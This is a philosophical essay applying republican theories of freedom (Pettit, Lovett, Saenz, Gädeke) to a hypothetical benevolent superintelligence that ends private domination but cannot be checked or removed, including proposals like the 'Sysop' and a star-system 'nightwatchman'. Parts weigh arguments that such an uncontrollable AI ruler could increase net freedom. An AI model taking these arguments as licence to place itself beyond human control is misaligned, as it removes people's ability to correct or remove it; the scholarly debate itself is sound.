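# Would a superintelligence that ended private domination make people freer? The republican case for and against

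## Private domination, state domination and the case to be judged

In contemporary political philosophy, republicanism is a theory of freedom. Its central claim is that a person is free when no one else holds unchecked power to interfere in that person's choices. The theory is unrelated to the American Republican Party and is about more than not having a king. The idea comes from ancient Rome. Machiavelli and the English and American revolutionaries adopted it, and the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit gave it its present form.

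Suppose a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in almost every domain, ended abuse, exploitation and coercion among people, and nothing could check the superintelligence itself. Would people be freer than before? Republicans have reasons for either answer. The superintelligence would stop violent husbands, exploitative employers and slaveholders, which any republican should welcome. But everyone would also live under a ruler stronger than any monarch, and republicans have argued against all-powerful rulers for two thousand years.

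### The master who never interferes

Domination is a power to interfere, and Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, lists four ways for one agent to interfere in another's choice: removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Replacing an option mostly means attaching a penalty to it. A landlord who will evict any tenant who keeps a dog replaces the option of keeping a dog with the option of keeping a dog and losing the flat. A reward that someone can turn down only adds an option, as Pettit (2024) points out in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, but a benefit that nobody can turn down interferes with choice and reduces freedom just as a penalty does, however welcome it is.

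Domination requires none of this to happen. The standard illustration is a slave with a kind master. The law lets the master whip, sell or lock up the slave at any moment, but this master is good-natured or lazy and never does. Isaiah Berlin made famous the view that being free means nobody interferes with you, so on his view this slave has a good deal of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry points out that this has odd implications. The kind master's slave would be freer than a cruel master's, and a slave who learned to read the master's moods, and so to stay out of trouble, would become freer even though nothing about slavery had changed. Republicans grant that both slaves have gained something worth having, but deny that it is freedom, because the slaves can still do as they like only with the master's permission.

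Berlin compared the options in a free choice to open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. The doorkeeper is then ultimately in charge, even while every door stays open.

Since William Paley in 1785, critics have suspected that "non-domination" is just an obscure name for secure non-interference. They think having a master is bad because he might turn nasty, so there is little to complain of when that risk is tiny. This matters here because a benevolent superintelligence might bring the risk close to zero. Republicans reply that a slave can be made safe from the whip by improving the master's character or by taking away his power, but only the second leaves the slave without a master. Anyone who finds the two remedies equally good will see little to worry about in a kind superintelligence, and a definition of non-domination is unlikely to change their mind.

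### What makes power "uncontrolled"

Pettit's best-known definition dates from 1997. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes it while asking whether a friendly AI would dominate people. One agent dominates another to the extent that it has:

1. the capacity to interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in some of the choices open to the other.

A year earlier, Pettit had worded the middle condition as "with impunity and at will", which is perhaps easier to picture. *Digital Domination* (2025) reproduces the passage. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) reverses the definition to define freedom. On its account, a person A is free to do something or not do it to the degree that no agent B, whether an individual or an organised group, has the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in the choice. Illness and bad weather dominate nobody, though they can make a person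 vulnerable to somebody who does. Both definitions allow for degrees of domination.

Pettit came to prefer "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary" because it is clearer, though his view stayed the same. "Arbitrary" wrongly suggests randomness, but a master who beats his slaves every Monday at nine has as much power over them as one who beats them on impulse. It also wrongly suggests injustice. Pettit warns against confusing an arbitrary power of interference, meaning an unchecked one, with a power to interfere arbitrarily, meaning wrongly. Republicans object to unchecked power however its holder uses it, because even a master who always intervened wisely and fairly would still dominate.

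Discretion alone does not make power dominating either. The US Congress gives the Federal Reserve wide discretion, but republicans do not think the bank therefore dominates Americans, provided it has to answer for pursuing known goals by permitted means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two accounts of what counts as enough control. On Lovett's procedural account, power is controlled when effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it and would still do so if circumstances changed. This is roughly the rule of law. The democratic account, which Pettit favours, goes further and requires that the people subject to the power control it themselves, directly or indirectly. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses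 her the key that evening, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

The two readings could lead to different verdicts on an AI. If an outside mechanism held a superintelligence to a fixed, public code that no living person could amend, a proceduralist might accept that its power was under control, but a democrat would not, because the people living under the code would have no say in it.

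Republicans of both kinds agree that goodwill is not control. Lovett and Pettit require protection that holds even if A's wishes about what to do change and, more importantly, even if B's wishes about what A does change. Protection that depends on B's goodwill fails this test, however unlikely B is to turn hostile. Probability still matters to Lovett and Pettit because no protection is perfect. They want the chance of non-interference to be as high as possible in each scenario where B turns hostile, however improbable the scenario.

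The philosopher Niko Kolodny has criticised republicans for worrying about remote possibilities. Pettit replies by distinguishing domination from the risk of it. It is always possible that some agent will one day acquire power over a given person, and that risk deserves concern in proportion to its likelihood. Domination exists only where an agent already there could interfere if it chose to. The kind master has that power over the slave now, even if he never uses it.

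### Basic liberties and the eyeball test

Nobody can have protection in every choice, and republicans ask for it only in the basic liberties, the important choices that everyone in a society can exercise together. Lovett and Pettit list speech, association, residence, employment, ownership and exchange. Because everyone must be able to exercise them together, the basic liberties cannot include taking whatever one likes, since two people cannot both take the same thing, or driving on whichever side of the road one chooses. Pettit adds that the choices must keep their appeal when others make them too. A liberty to address a meeting whenever one wishes would be worthless if everyone in the room used it at once. Law and custom therefore have to set limits on the liberties, as the rules of the road and the rules of debate do, and the resulting list will vary with culture and technology.

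Pettit uses the eyeball test to judge how much protection is enough. People pass when they can look one another in the eye without any reason for fear or deference that comes from the other's power to interfere. The test depends on whether people have such a reason, not on how they feel, so a defiant slave who stares the master down fails it and a timid citizen with good legal protection passes. It doesn't require equal wealth, so some people may travel by private plane while others take the bus, but it rules out wealth that lets the rich push the poor around. Pettit thinks that meeting the test would probably take a lot of redistribution.

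### Two sources of domination

The kind master is a private person. Roman writers called private power over others *dominium* and the public power of the state *imperium*. Pettit (2003), in *Culture in the Constitution of a Republic*, describes the free Roman citizen as protected against both.

An employer who can sack staff for talking politics is a modern case of private domination. At election time the employer may let everyone say what they think, but the staff then have what Pettit calls latitude, not liberty, since they speak by permission. A colony whose imperial rulers mostly neglect it is a case of state domination. The colonists have no political rights, but they pay little tax and seldom see an official. Joseph Priestley, writing about the American colonies in 1769, thought this was still servitude, because a parliament that could compel the colonists to pay one penny could use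 the same power to take their last. If the colony became independent and its new government passed more laws than the old one, Berlin's view would imply that its people had lost freedom, though most people would say they had gained it.

Republicans accuse their rivals of overlooking either private or state domination. Libertarians, as Pettit describes them, fear the state but don't object to a powerful boss or husband as long as he behaves well. Communitarians, republicans say, worry too little about what a majority can do through the state. A republican has to oppose both kinds of domination, which creates a problem for the theory.

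Without law, private domination persists because the stronger party does as it likes. Republicans therefore want a capable state, with criminal law against violence, family and employment law to protect people in weak positions, and welfare provision so that nobody has to accept a master in order to eat. They think well-made law creates freedom, rather than sacrificing some of it for another good, because being free just is having this sort of protection. But as Pettit concedes, a state able to do all this will probably have enough power to dominate its citizens. How to weigh private domination (*dominium*) against state domination (*imperium*) depends partly on whether non-domination is a goal to promote or a limit to respect.

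The traditional solution keeps the state's power but puts it under popular control through elections, independent courts, divided government, a free press and the right to challenge officials. Pettit's second test of whether this works is the tough-luck test. People who dislike a decision should have reason to see it as bad luck under a system they share in controlling, rather than as the work of a hostile will. For example, a citizen may be furious that a new prison is being built next door and still be able to see the decision as bad luck.

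Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that popular control of the state does not end domination, because people who can control the state can also gang up on any individual, and nobody controls the people. Pettit replies that "the people" are not the right sort of agent to do this. Unlike a government, which can form new plans for new situations, the people as a whole can act together only on the few plans that their institutions lay out for them, such as voting a government out. Similarly, drivers collectively keep to the rules of the road, but that doesn't mean they could collectively decide to attack cyclists. Pettit's reply seems more convincing for a settled constitutional democracy than for a country with a determined majority and an unpopular minority. If it works at all, it is because the final check lies with a body too loosely organised to turn on anyone at will. A superintelligence,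 by contrast, would have a single will and an unlimited capacity to form new plans.

### The case

In a 1997 passage that Luck quotes, Pettit wondered whether human beings could run a republic of this kind, and allowed that perhaps only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain it. Luck takes this as a sign that Pettit's own intuitions might favour a super-AI as the founder of a free state. The remark seems weak evidence for that, because Pettit was worrying that his proposals, including the checks on the state, asked too much of people.

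In the case to be judged, a superintelligence reliably prevents human beings from abusing, exploiting or coercing one another. It is benevolent and otherwise leaves people alone, so they work, talk, travel and marry as they please. No person or institution can check or remove it.

"Can" here means can in practice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) illustrates this with central banks, whose independence is tolerable partly because legislators can change the bank's mandate and sometimes do. A legal right to override a superintelligence would be no use to people who were unable to exercise it, so giving a parliament a ceremonial off-switch would not change the case. Redesigning the institution, the usual republican remedy, would not help much either, because the power would come from the gap in ability rather than the design of the office.

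The case also assumes that the superintelligence is an agent. Most republicans hold that only agents dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* entry describes a thought experiment by Gwilym David Blunt in which a legislator sets up an oppressive regime and dies, leaving behind automatons that enforce his will and that nobody can reprogram. He is dead, the automatons are too simple to be agents, and the group that benefits cannot control them, so it is hard to name a dominator other than the system itself. The superintelligence avoids this problem because it pursues goals, adjusts its plans to circumstances and knows what it could do to people. That knowledge matters because Pettit denies that an agent unaware of its own means really has the power to interfere.

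Whether states survive remains open. If they do, people live under both a government and a superintelligence, and officials may go on dominating them unless the superintelligence restrains officials too. If states disappear, the superintelligence takes over the work of protecting people. Either way, its power is closer to *imperium* than to *dominium* because it rules a whole population, though it is not a government in the ordinary sense.

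The other question is whether its goodwill is guaranteed. Like the kind master, it might be sincerely benevolent but able to change, or its design might make it incapable of ever wanting to harm anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit held in 2012 that only external checks reduce domination, except that inner obstacles also count if they disable an agent as a deep-seated neurosis would. This exception does not cover a superintelligence that merely keeps choosing to be kind, but it is less clear whether it covers one that could not choose otherwise.

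## Non-domination as a goal to promote or a limit to respect

The superintelligence would end one sort of domination and introduce another, even if its goodwill were guaranteed. Asking whether people would be freer overall makes sense only if we may accept one sort of domination to end the other. Someone who thinks no agent may hold uncontrolled power over people, whatever that power prevents, would reject the superintelligence however many slaves it freed, much as someone who thinks torture is always wrong rejects it however much information it yields.

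Philosophers distinguish promoting a value from respecting it as a limit, or "honouring" it. To promote peace is to act so that there is as much peace as possible, which may mean fighting a short war to prevent a long one. A pacifist respects peace as a limit and refuses to fight in either war. The same distinction applies to non-domination. Suppose a government could free a hundred thousand slaves only by putting a province of ten thousand people under a general's absolute and permanent power. If one person's domination is as bad as another's, a government that promotes non-domination will do it, while one that respects non-domination as a limit will refuse, even though refusing leaves ninety thousand more people with masters.

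Ordinary politics contains smaller versions of this trade-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that laws meant to make people free can create new arbitrary power. Prosecutors with wide discretion may help suppress violence, but they also gain power over defendants. A benefit that lets a worker leave a bad boss may make her dependent on the official who decides whether she gets it. Republicans tend to treat these as design faults. Some would replace discretionary benefits with an unconditional basic income, for example, so that no official decides who gets the money. A good redesign makes the trade-off unnecessary, but nobody can redesign the superintelligence's power.

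### Pettit's case for promotion

In the third chapter of *Republicanism* (1997), "Non-domination as a Political Ideal", Pettit argues that the state should promote non-domination as much as it can, not just avoid dominating anyone itself. This makes him a consequentialist, someone who judges institutions by their results. Carla Saenz (2008), in *Republicanism: An Unattractive Version of Liberalism*, points out that neither the older republicans nor Skinner took this view. It is Pettit's own addition, and a republican could drop it and keep the rest.

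In a passage that Saenz quotes, Pettit considers what would follow if promoting non-domination required arrangements that were "intuitively repulsive to our moral sense". He writes that we might then well wonder whether non-domination was an adequate political ideal or, if we stayed confident that it was, whether the right policy was to honour it rather than promote it. He does not say that promotion ever does require anything repulsive, or that a state should go ahead if it did, and he is writing about repulsive arrangements in general rather than unchecked rulers in particular. He also accepts Montesquieu's remark that one must sometimes draw a veil over liberty "for a moment", but under a superintelligence that nobody could remove, the veil would be permanent.

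Pettit answers the worry by arguing that his ideal survives the test of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. He thinks that, on reflection, we approve of the institutions needed to promote non-domination. Saenz replies that this begs the question, because whether the ideal passes the test depends on whether promoting it leads to repulsive arrangements, which is what was in doubt.

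Her complaint seems fair, but the test is still useful. Pettit had in mind institutions that human states might adopt, and a principle can work for all of those and still go wrong on a new case, such as an irremovable, kindly, all-powerful ruler. Anyone who finds such a ruler repulsive can cite Pettit's own concession as a reason to switch from promoting non-domination to honouring it, but the concession gives no such reason to someone who finds the ruler attractive.

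Twenty years later, Pettit (2017) offered a more practical argument in *Political realism meets civic republicanism*. He says that a political philosophy should give a society a target to aim at, and not only a "deontological" constraint, meaning a requirement that the citizens must together satisfy because it is right, rather than for its results. His main example of the constraint approach is John Rawls, who asked what principles a just society would satisfy if everybody complied with them. Pettit objects that real people don't all comply. If many wealthy citizens respond to Rawls's principles by doing less than their best for society, we can condemn them, but the theory gives no guidance on what to do if that has no effect.

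A target does give guidance, because we can rank imperfect societies by how close they are likely to come to it. Pettit's target is the equal enjoyment of non-domination. To rank two regimes, he would ask how likely each is to deliver non-domination, for how many people, how intensely and over how wide a range of choices, and then weight the answers. Utilitarians compare regimes in the same way, using happiness. Pettit admits that some regimes may have no definite ranking, but he thinks that people who measure poverty face similar difficulties and manage well enough.

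This argument works against a theory made up only of constraints. It is much weaker against a theory that has a target and also forbids certain ways of reaching it, since such a theory can still rank all the permitted regimes. A limit can also allow for degrees of breach. Judging how far a government has escaped control is no harder than judging how far an employer has, so we could rank imperfect governments by how badly they breach the limit.

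Lovett and Pettit remark that social structures should "maximize the expected nondomination" that a person enjoys, where "expected" means that each possible level of nondomination is weighted by its probability. Suppose one constitution is certain to protect half of a person's basic liberties, while another has a 60 per cent chance of protecting all of them and a 40 per cent chance of protecting none. The expected protection is 0.5 under the first and 0.6 under the second, so the second is better by this standard.

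Since goodwill does not count as protection, the superintelligence's kindness adds nothing to expected non-domination, but even a small chance that people could check its power would add something. Their remark also concerns a single person, so it doesn't establish that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Pettit takes that further step in the 2017 paper when he includes the number of people in his ranking.

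### Three rules for judging the case

A republican who wants to judge the superintelligence could put all domination into one sum. Let P be the private domination that it removes, S the state domination that it removes by restraining officials, and A the domination that its own power adds. On the single-sum rule, people gain non-domination overall when

P + S > A.

If governments carry on as before, S is zero, so ending the power of traffickers, employers and violent husbands must alone outweigh A. All of these are also hard to quantify.

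Under the single-sum rule, it doesn't matter who does the protecting. Simon Cotton makes a related point about the workplace in *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*. A state can protect workers from domineering bosses by paying benefits generous enough that they can afford to resign, or it can ban the contracts that put them at a boss's mercy. Cotton argues that the aim of minimising domination gives no reason to choose one over the other. An unchecked superintelligence would likewise be one method among others, and it would have to produce better results than the rest, because someone who promotes non-domination wants as much of it as possible. P + S > A shows only that the superintelligence improves on the baseline, and a weaker AI that people could switch off might improve on it by more.

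Cotton also states a rule under which private and state domination are never added together. The state should aim to reduce private domination, but it must not dominate people in doing so. A police force should stop as many violent husbands as it can, but not by acquiring the power to lock up anyone it likes. The superintelligence fails this aim-and-limit rule, however large P is.

The superintelligence violates a limit on domination even if it never harms anyone. A person can respect a limit on lying by telling the truth, but good behaviour isn't enough to respect a limit on domination, because dominating people means having uncontrolled power over them, even if that power is never used. To respect the limit, the superintelligence would have to give up its power or put itself under people's control, and in the case considered here it has done neither.

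The aim-and-limit rule works best when the baseline is a decent democracy, because the government stays more or less within the limit and the superintelligence does not. But a dictator's subjects already live under a ruler they cannot check. The dictator and the superintelligence both breach the limit, and a strict limit gives no way to choose between them. Pettit's complaint about Rawls applies here. Defenders of the rule could reply by making the limit a matter of degree and giving it priority, comparing state domination first and private domination only to break ties. Even then, the dictator might dominate less on the first comparison, since dictators grow old and their soldiers sometimes desert them.

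Kantian republicans go further and reject totals altogether. Lovett and Pettit say that republicans usually value non-domination because it makes a person's life go better. They contrast this with the view of the German philosopher Rainer Forst, who bases it on what people owe one another. Forst holds that every person has a right to justification, which means that nobody may subject others to power without being able to justify it to them as equals, and that those others must have the standing to demand the justification. The provincials under the absolute general could complain that nobody had justified his power to them, and pointing out that ninety thousand other people were better off wouldn't answer the complaint.

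This individual-claim rule is stricter than the aim-and-limit rule. A government that follows the aim-and-limit rule may still total private domination across people, so it could strip a hundred workers of legal protection if that protected a thousand others. Under the individual-claim rule, each of the hundred could object. The rule also implies that the superintelligence wrongs everyone it rules, including those it rescues from private domination.

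Treating non-domination as a side-constraint, a limit on permissible action, is difficult because people who are already dominated have claims too. A trafficked woman has a claim against her traffickers and, very plausibly, a claim on everyone else for help. If only the superintelligence would ever free her, it seems hard to tell her that she must stay where she is so that people who are already safe can avoid having a ruler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that those who treat non-domination as a side-constraint still have to say how it ranks against other side-constraints. In this case, non-domination counts both for freeing her and against giving everyone else a ruler. A Kantian can consistently answer that the constraint forbids dominating some people even to rescue others, though this would leave her with her traffickers.

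The conflict would disappear if the superintelligence left everyone less dominated than before. Pettit mentions Amartya Sen's point that one regime can rank above another by being better for some people and worse for none, which requires no adding across persons. But the superintelligence would probably not meet that standard. A well-protected citizen with a fair employer and no violent relatives would escape very little private domination and acquire a ruler she could not remove. A Kantian could dispute even the trafficked woman's gain, on the grounds that she had a claim to have no master and has received a kinder one.

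### Whether promotion licenses a despot

Saenz argues that Pettit's theory legitimises domination by the state, and two of her arguments bear on the superintelligence. The first starts from the 1997 book's account of arbitrary power, which says that interference is not arbitrary if it tracks the relevant interests and ideas of the people affected. A ruler who knew what was good for people could then force it on them without dominating them. Saenz suggests that a government could ban fizzy drinks and make everyone exercise for an hour a day. She also recalls that colonisers told the native peoples of Latin America that Christianity was in their interest because it would save their souls, and eventually convinced them. A superintelligence would presumably track people's interests better than any human government. On this account, A might be close to zero, and the sum would easily favour the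 superintelligence.

Republicans have since ruled this out by defining arbitrary power as unchecked power, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that some passages of the 1997 book may have suggested otherwise. The book also contained a safeguard, which Saenz quotes. Pettit wrote that actual consent does not make power non-arbitrary, and that people need "the permanent possibility of effectively contesting it". So even a unanimous vote to install the superintelligence would leave its power uncontrolled if nobody could challenge it afterward. Saenz thinks this safeguard is weak because people who have come to believe that their domination is good for them won't contest it. That is a problem for human societies, but it doesn't help the case for the superintelligence, which nobody could contest effectively even if they wanted to.

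Saenz's other argument is that if non-domination is a goal, some total of it might justify any means, so no individual is safe from being sacrificed to it. Pettit warned in 1997 that a state powerful enough to protect people more and more effectively becomes a greater threat to freedom than anything it protects against. Saenz replies that Pettit sets no moral limit on how far the state may go. She adds that promoting non-domination at best makes domination improbable, whereas Pettit himself insists that the powerful must be unable to interfere arbitrarily, not merely unlikely to do so. She concludes that only a deontological theory can guarantee that.

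The last step seems mistaken. A promoter can try to make interference inaccessible, and Lovett and Pettit's standard of expected non-domination requires them to. But a moral limit doesn't make interference inaccessible just by being correct. A king may sincerely accept that he must never interfere with his subjects' liberties and still have the power to do so. Taking that power away requires institutions, whether people justify them as promoting non-domination or as respecting it.

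Saenz's worry about totals is harder to dismiss. Pettit's best reply is that non-domination, the value he wants to promote, counts against despots from the start. Someone who wanted to minimise interference might welcome the superintelligence, since it prevents a vast amount of interference and commits very little, apart from stopping abusers. But minimising domination means counting all of its power against it, however kindly it behaves, and that power reaches every choice of every person and is greater than almost any private master has had. This is a good reason to think that promoting non-domination would seldom favour a despot. It may be enough to answer Saenz in the case of human despots, who also abuse their power and let their friends do the same.

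But the reply depends on the total amount of domination. In a world where nearly everybody was a slave, replacing all the masters with one ruler might well reduce domination, and someone who wanted to promote non-domination would have to approve if nothing better was available. Pettit's insistence on equality wouldn't change this, because the superintelligence would have the same power over everyone. To reject the replacement, Pettit would need to fall back on his 1997 concession and stop treating non-domination as a goal to promote, or show that his theory contains another requirement that the superintelligence fails.

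### Social justice and political legitimacy

His theory does appear to contain one. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit treats "horizontal" domination among citizens as a matter of social justice, and "vertical" domination of citizens by their state as a matter of political legitimacy. Under the superintelligence, people might pass the eyeball test with all their neighbours, employers and spouses, which would be close to perfect social justice by republican standards, while their ruler was wholly illegitimate.

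Pettit identifies three powers that can make a state dominating: the power to pen people inside its borders, to single out individuals for different treatment, and to choose the laws as it pleases, even if they apply to everyone alike. The superintelligence would have all three, whether or not it used them. Promising to follow strict rules would not make it legitimate. Kolodny sets conditions for acceptable government, such as officials acting only for impersonal reasons and being bound by their own decisions. Pettit objects that officials might meet these conditions just by choosing to, whereas conditions that protect people from domination have to be imposed on officials under a constitution that the people uphold.

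There is good evidence that Pettit regards legitimacy as a separate requirement. The 2026 paper calls for popular control of the state and does not suggest that people should accept an uncontrolled state if it protects them well enough. The 2017 paper lists "the claims of democracy" among the demands on a political theory, and Pettit says there that a theory could meet this demand and fail to set a target, or the reverse. If popular control is a separate requirement, he can reject the superintelligence regardless of its net effect on domination. In effect, he would be following the aim-and-limit rule.

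Liggett (2013), by contrast, reads Pettit as valuing mixed government and civic virtue only as means of promoting non-domination, which Pettit calls the supreme political value. If popular control is also only a means, people should give it up when a better one is available, and a benevolent superintelligence might be one.

Pettit could answer that popular control is part of what non-domination is, as well as a means to it. He compares the laws that protect citizens from one another to antibodies: being immune consists in having them, so immunity is not a separate effect that they cause. Pettit makes the comparison only for relations among citizens, but it extends naturally to relations with the state. Being undominated by a ruler would then consist in having a share in controlling it, and no amount of benevolence could replace that share.

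If popular control is part of non-domination, then the superintelligence's kindness cannot reduce A, but that doesn't show that A is larger than P + S. A promoter could accept the whole antibody argument, agree that everyone under the superintelligence lacks an important part of their freedom, and still choose the superintelligence because people would lack more freedom without it.

One response is to stop treating non-domination as a goal to promote. McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, divides Pettit's theory into the ideal of non-domination, an account of constitutional democracy, and a consequentialist framework. He thinks republicans who want an egalitarian theory of justice may do better without the framework, but cannot separate the ideal from constitutional democracy. He is not writing about all-powerful rulers, but a republican who took his advice would have a reason to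 reject the superintelligence, since it offers non-domination without constitutional democracy.

Pettit is probably not committed to accepting the superintelligence, but he cannot both reject it in every possible case and promote non-domination without restriction. If he requires popular control even when giving it up would reduce total domination, he treats non-domination by the state as a limit to respect. If popular control is only part of what the state should maximise, a large enough reduction in private domination could outweigh its loss. The 2026 paper does not say whether justice or legitimacy should give way when they conflict. Perhaps the question has not seemed urgent because human rulers whom nobody could check have rarely been good at protecting wives from husbands or workers from bosses.

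## How a superintelligence could remove private domination

By assumption, the superintelligence would be very good at protecting wives from husbands and workers from bosses. How much freedom this would bring depends on how much private domination there is now. It also depends on whether the superintelligence would take power away from husbands and bosses or just stop them from using it.

### Private domination and how much of it there is

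Pettit names several relationships in which one side may have largely unchecked power over the other: those of spouses, employers and workers, corporations and consumers, and wardens and prisoners. He also includes people who merely happen to get a chance to hurt others, neglect their interests or break a contract with them.

The power has various sources. A husband may be stronger than his wife, control the bank account and live in a place where the police treat beatings as a family matter. An employer can cut off a worker's income, and a lender who can call in a loan at any time can ruin the borrower. A mugger needs only a weapon and a quiet street, while a trafficker often has several holds over the same person, such as a confiscated passport and an invented debt.

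Imagine that Ruth packs fish at a cannery in a town where hardly anyone else is hiring. Colin, the owner, can sack her for any reason or none. He also lent her the money for a car and can demand repayment whenever he likes. Ruth wants to speak at a town meeting against Colin's plan to pump waste into the bay. Colin is easygoing and has never punished anybody for an opinion, but he could, so he dominates Ruth in one of her basic liberties, freedom of speech.

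Nobody has counted the people in Ruth's position. Official statistics cover only people whom somebody has actually harmed or coerced. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, or about 3.5 in every thousand. According to Statista, a data company, private parties had imposed 23.6 million of these cases and states 3.9 million, so about one case in seven was state domination. The total had risen by 11 per cent since 2016, but much of that was due to population growth, since the rate had risen only from 3.4 per thousand. The UN's figure for modern slavery, which includes forced marriage, was 50 million (UN News, *50 million people in modern slavery*, 2022).

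Violence by partners is far more common. The World Health Organization's *Violence against Women Prevalence Estimates 2023* (2025) reports that partners have physically or sexually assaulted an estimated 682 million women aged 15 or older. They assaulted an estimated 316 million, or 11 per cent of women in that age group, in the previous twelve months, according to the WHO announcement carried by SAMRC, South Africa's medical research council. Partner violence has fallen by only 0.2 per cent a year over two decades.

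All these figures measure interference. A woman's survey answer can show whether her husband hit her last year, but not whether he could have done so and got away with it. If two husbands are equally strong and have equally little to fear from the police, but only one hits his wife, republicans think that both men dominate their wives. Only the wife who was hit is counted among the 316 million. Other women escape violence through habits that domination teaches, such as never contradicting their husbands, and may truthfully report a year without violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Victoria Costa on women who avoid interference by "seduction, ingratiation, [or] avoidance".

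The WHO's two totals also imply that about 366 million women have suffered partner violence at some point but not in the past year. Some have left, and some live with men who have changed. Others presumably live with men who haven't hit them lately because the women remember the last time and do what the men want. The totals don't show how many women are in each group.

Some critics think that actual harm is a better measure of domination than republicans allow. Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but only ever beats up black children. It seems odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much. A republican can reply that the black children are worse off because they are beaten as well as being at the bully's mercy, and that domination is not the only evil. That seems right, but it means that a superintelligence could do a great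 deal of good by ending violence even if it reduced domination very little.

The official figures can also overstate domination. If a man hits his girlfriend once, and she has him arrested the same evening and never sees him again, he has interfered with her, but he probably never could have done so with impunity. Such cases are probably few compared with the wives, workers and debtors whose dominators don't interfere with them. The number of people under private domination is therefore probably well above the official counts, but estimating the difference would require studying laws, savings and job markets as well as injuries.

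### Whether a mugger dominates

Republicans disagree about whether an opportunistic attacker dominates anyone, and so about whether stopping him would reduce domination. Ending such attacks would still be a great good, whatever one thinks about freedom. The WHO estimates that 263 million women have suffered sexual assault by someone other than a partner since the age of 15, and warns in its fact sheet *Violence against women* that the true prevalence is probably much higher.

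Dorothea Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020) discusses a man who points a gun at a woman in a park and demands her valuables. Pettit thinks the mugger dominates her, even if he is unimportant outside the park, because whatever she does next, she does only with his permission.

Gädeke asks when this domination starts. If it starts when the mugger draws his gun, he is already interfering, and republicans lose their distinctive claim that unused power is enough to dominate someone. If it starts earlier, because he could draw the gun, he seems to dominate everybody in range, including a man sunbathing on the grass who hasn't noticed him. Pettit requires that the mugger have the gun with him and know that the other person is vulnerable. Gädeke replies that this reduces the number of victims but doesn't settle whether the mere ability to shoot them is what matters.

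Gädeke's own answer is that domination requires robust power, which would survive a change in circumstances, and that only social structures can supply it. She compares two rapists. In a society where men and women are equals, a rapist can attack only while nobody else is around, and once somebody turns up, he faces arrest and punishment. In a sexist society, a rapist can attack in front of witnesses, because the police will ignore it and the court will blame the woman. Only the second man dominates women, and he can do so only because many other people, whom Gädeke calls peripheral agents, go along with it. The first man has what she calls opportunistic power. He is a dangerous criminal, but his victim keeps her standing as a free person, which the community vindicates when it punishes him.

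Her view implies, surprisingly, that if a society tolerates the mugging of women but not of men, an armed mugger in a park dominates the women he has noticed but none of the men. She has a good reason for accepting this, because even the best republic will have some crime. If every mugging involved domination, a republic could only ever make domination unlikely, and non-domination would begin to look like nothing more than a low probability of interference, as critics have said since Paley. Pettit's view is closer to how the victim would probably describe her situation, since it is hard to think of anyone more at another person's mercy than someone with a gun to her head.

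On Pettit's view, a superintelligence that stopped muggings would reduce private domination in any country. On Gädeke's view, it would make people in a well-run country safer but no less dominated, because the muggers there weren't dominating anyone.

Gädeke's theory also implies that a superintelligence could prevent every assault and still leave part of the domination in place. She thinks that a woman in a sexist society suffers "systemic" domination even if she has no husband, male boss or attacker, because she lives under norms that she had no share in making and that decide, for instance, what her "no" means. Pettit would say that the woman is merely at risk of domination until some man has power over her.

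Both would agree about Colin. His power comes from employment law and a lack of other jobs, and he will still have it tomorrow.

### Four ways to protect Ruth

The most direct method is to block each attempt to interfere. Ruth speaks at the meeting, Colin is furious and sends her a letter of dismissal, and the superintelligence stops the dismissal from taking effect, so her wages arrive on Friday as usual. Interference also includes threats and lies, so the superintelligence would have to counter those too. If Colin warned Ruth that anyone who spoke would lose their job, it would have to tell her that the threat was empty. If he told her that the meeting was off, it would have to correct him. Colin may properly sack someone for stealing, so the superintelligence would also have to distinguish real theft from a pretext.

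An early proposal for such an AI is the "Sysop", or system operator, which *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described as a likely result of building a benevolent superintelligence. A single AI would lie beneath everything in the solar system, much as an operating system lies beneath the programs on a computer. Yudkowsky worried that without a Sysop, somebody with advanced technology could build an impregnable community and torture trillions of minds inside it, or that, if there were many independent superintelligences, one would eventually attack the rest.

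The Sysop would step in when anyone tried to abuse another being, and might otherwise be invisible. In Yudkowsky's example, a man could do anything he liked with the matter he controlled, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, he would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but used it to show that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness". Republicans have never denied this, since the kind master in their argument doesn't meddle either.

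More recently, *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, proposed putting an unchallengeable superintelligence in every star system that people settle. It would enforce a short code that protects property rights and forbids anyone to destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. Otherwise the inhabitants could govern themselves as they wished. Such a nightwatchman would end only the kinds of private domination that its code covers. It would do nothing for Ruth, because the code would protect Colin's ownership of the cannery and wouldn't stop him from sacking her for making a speech.

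When the superintelligence blocks an act, it goes further than most laws. A law against political dismissals usually only punishes them, so if Colin faces a fine for sacking Ruth, he can still do it if he is willing to pay. Philosophers disagree about whether this leaves him with the power to interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view on which a person lacks the relevant power if he can't use it without punishment, even though he remains physically able to act. We wouldn't need that view to say that the superintelligence had removed Colin's power, because he could try to sack Ruth but couldn't succeed. However, his legal rights, his ownership of the cannery and her debt would not change.

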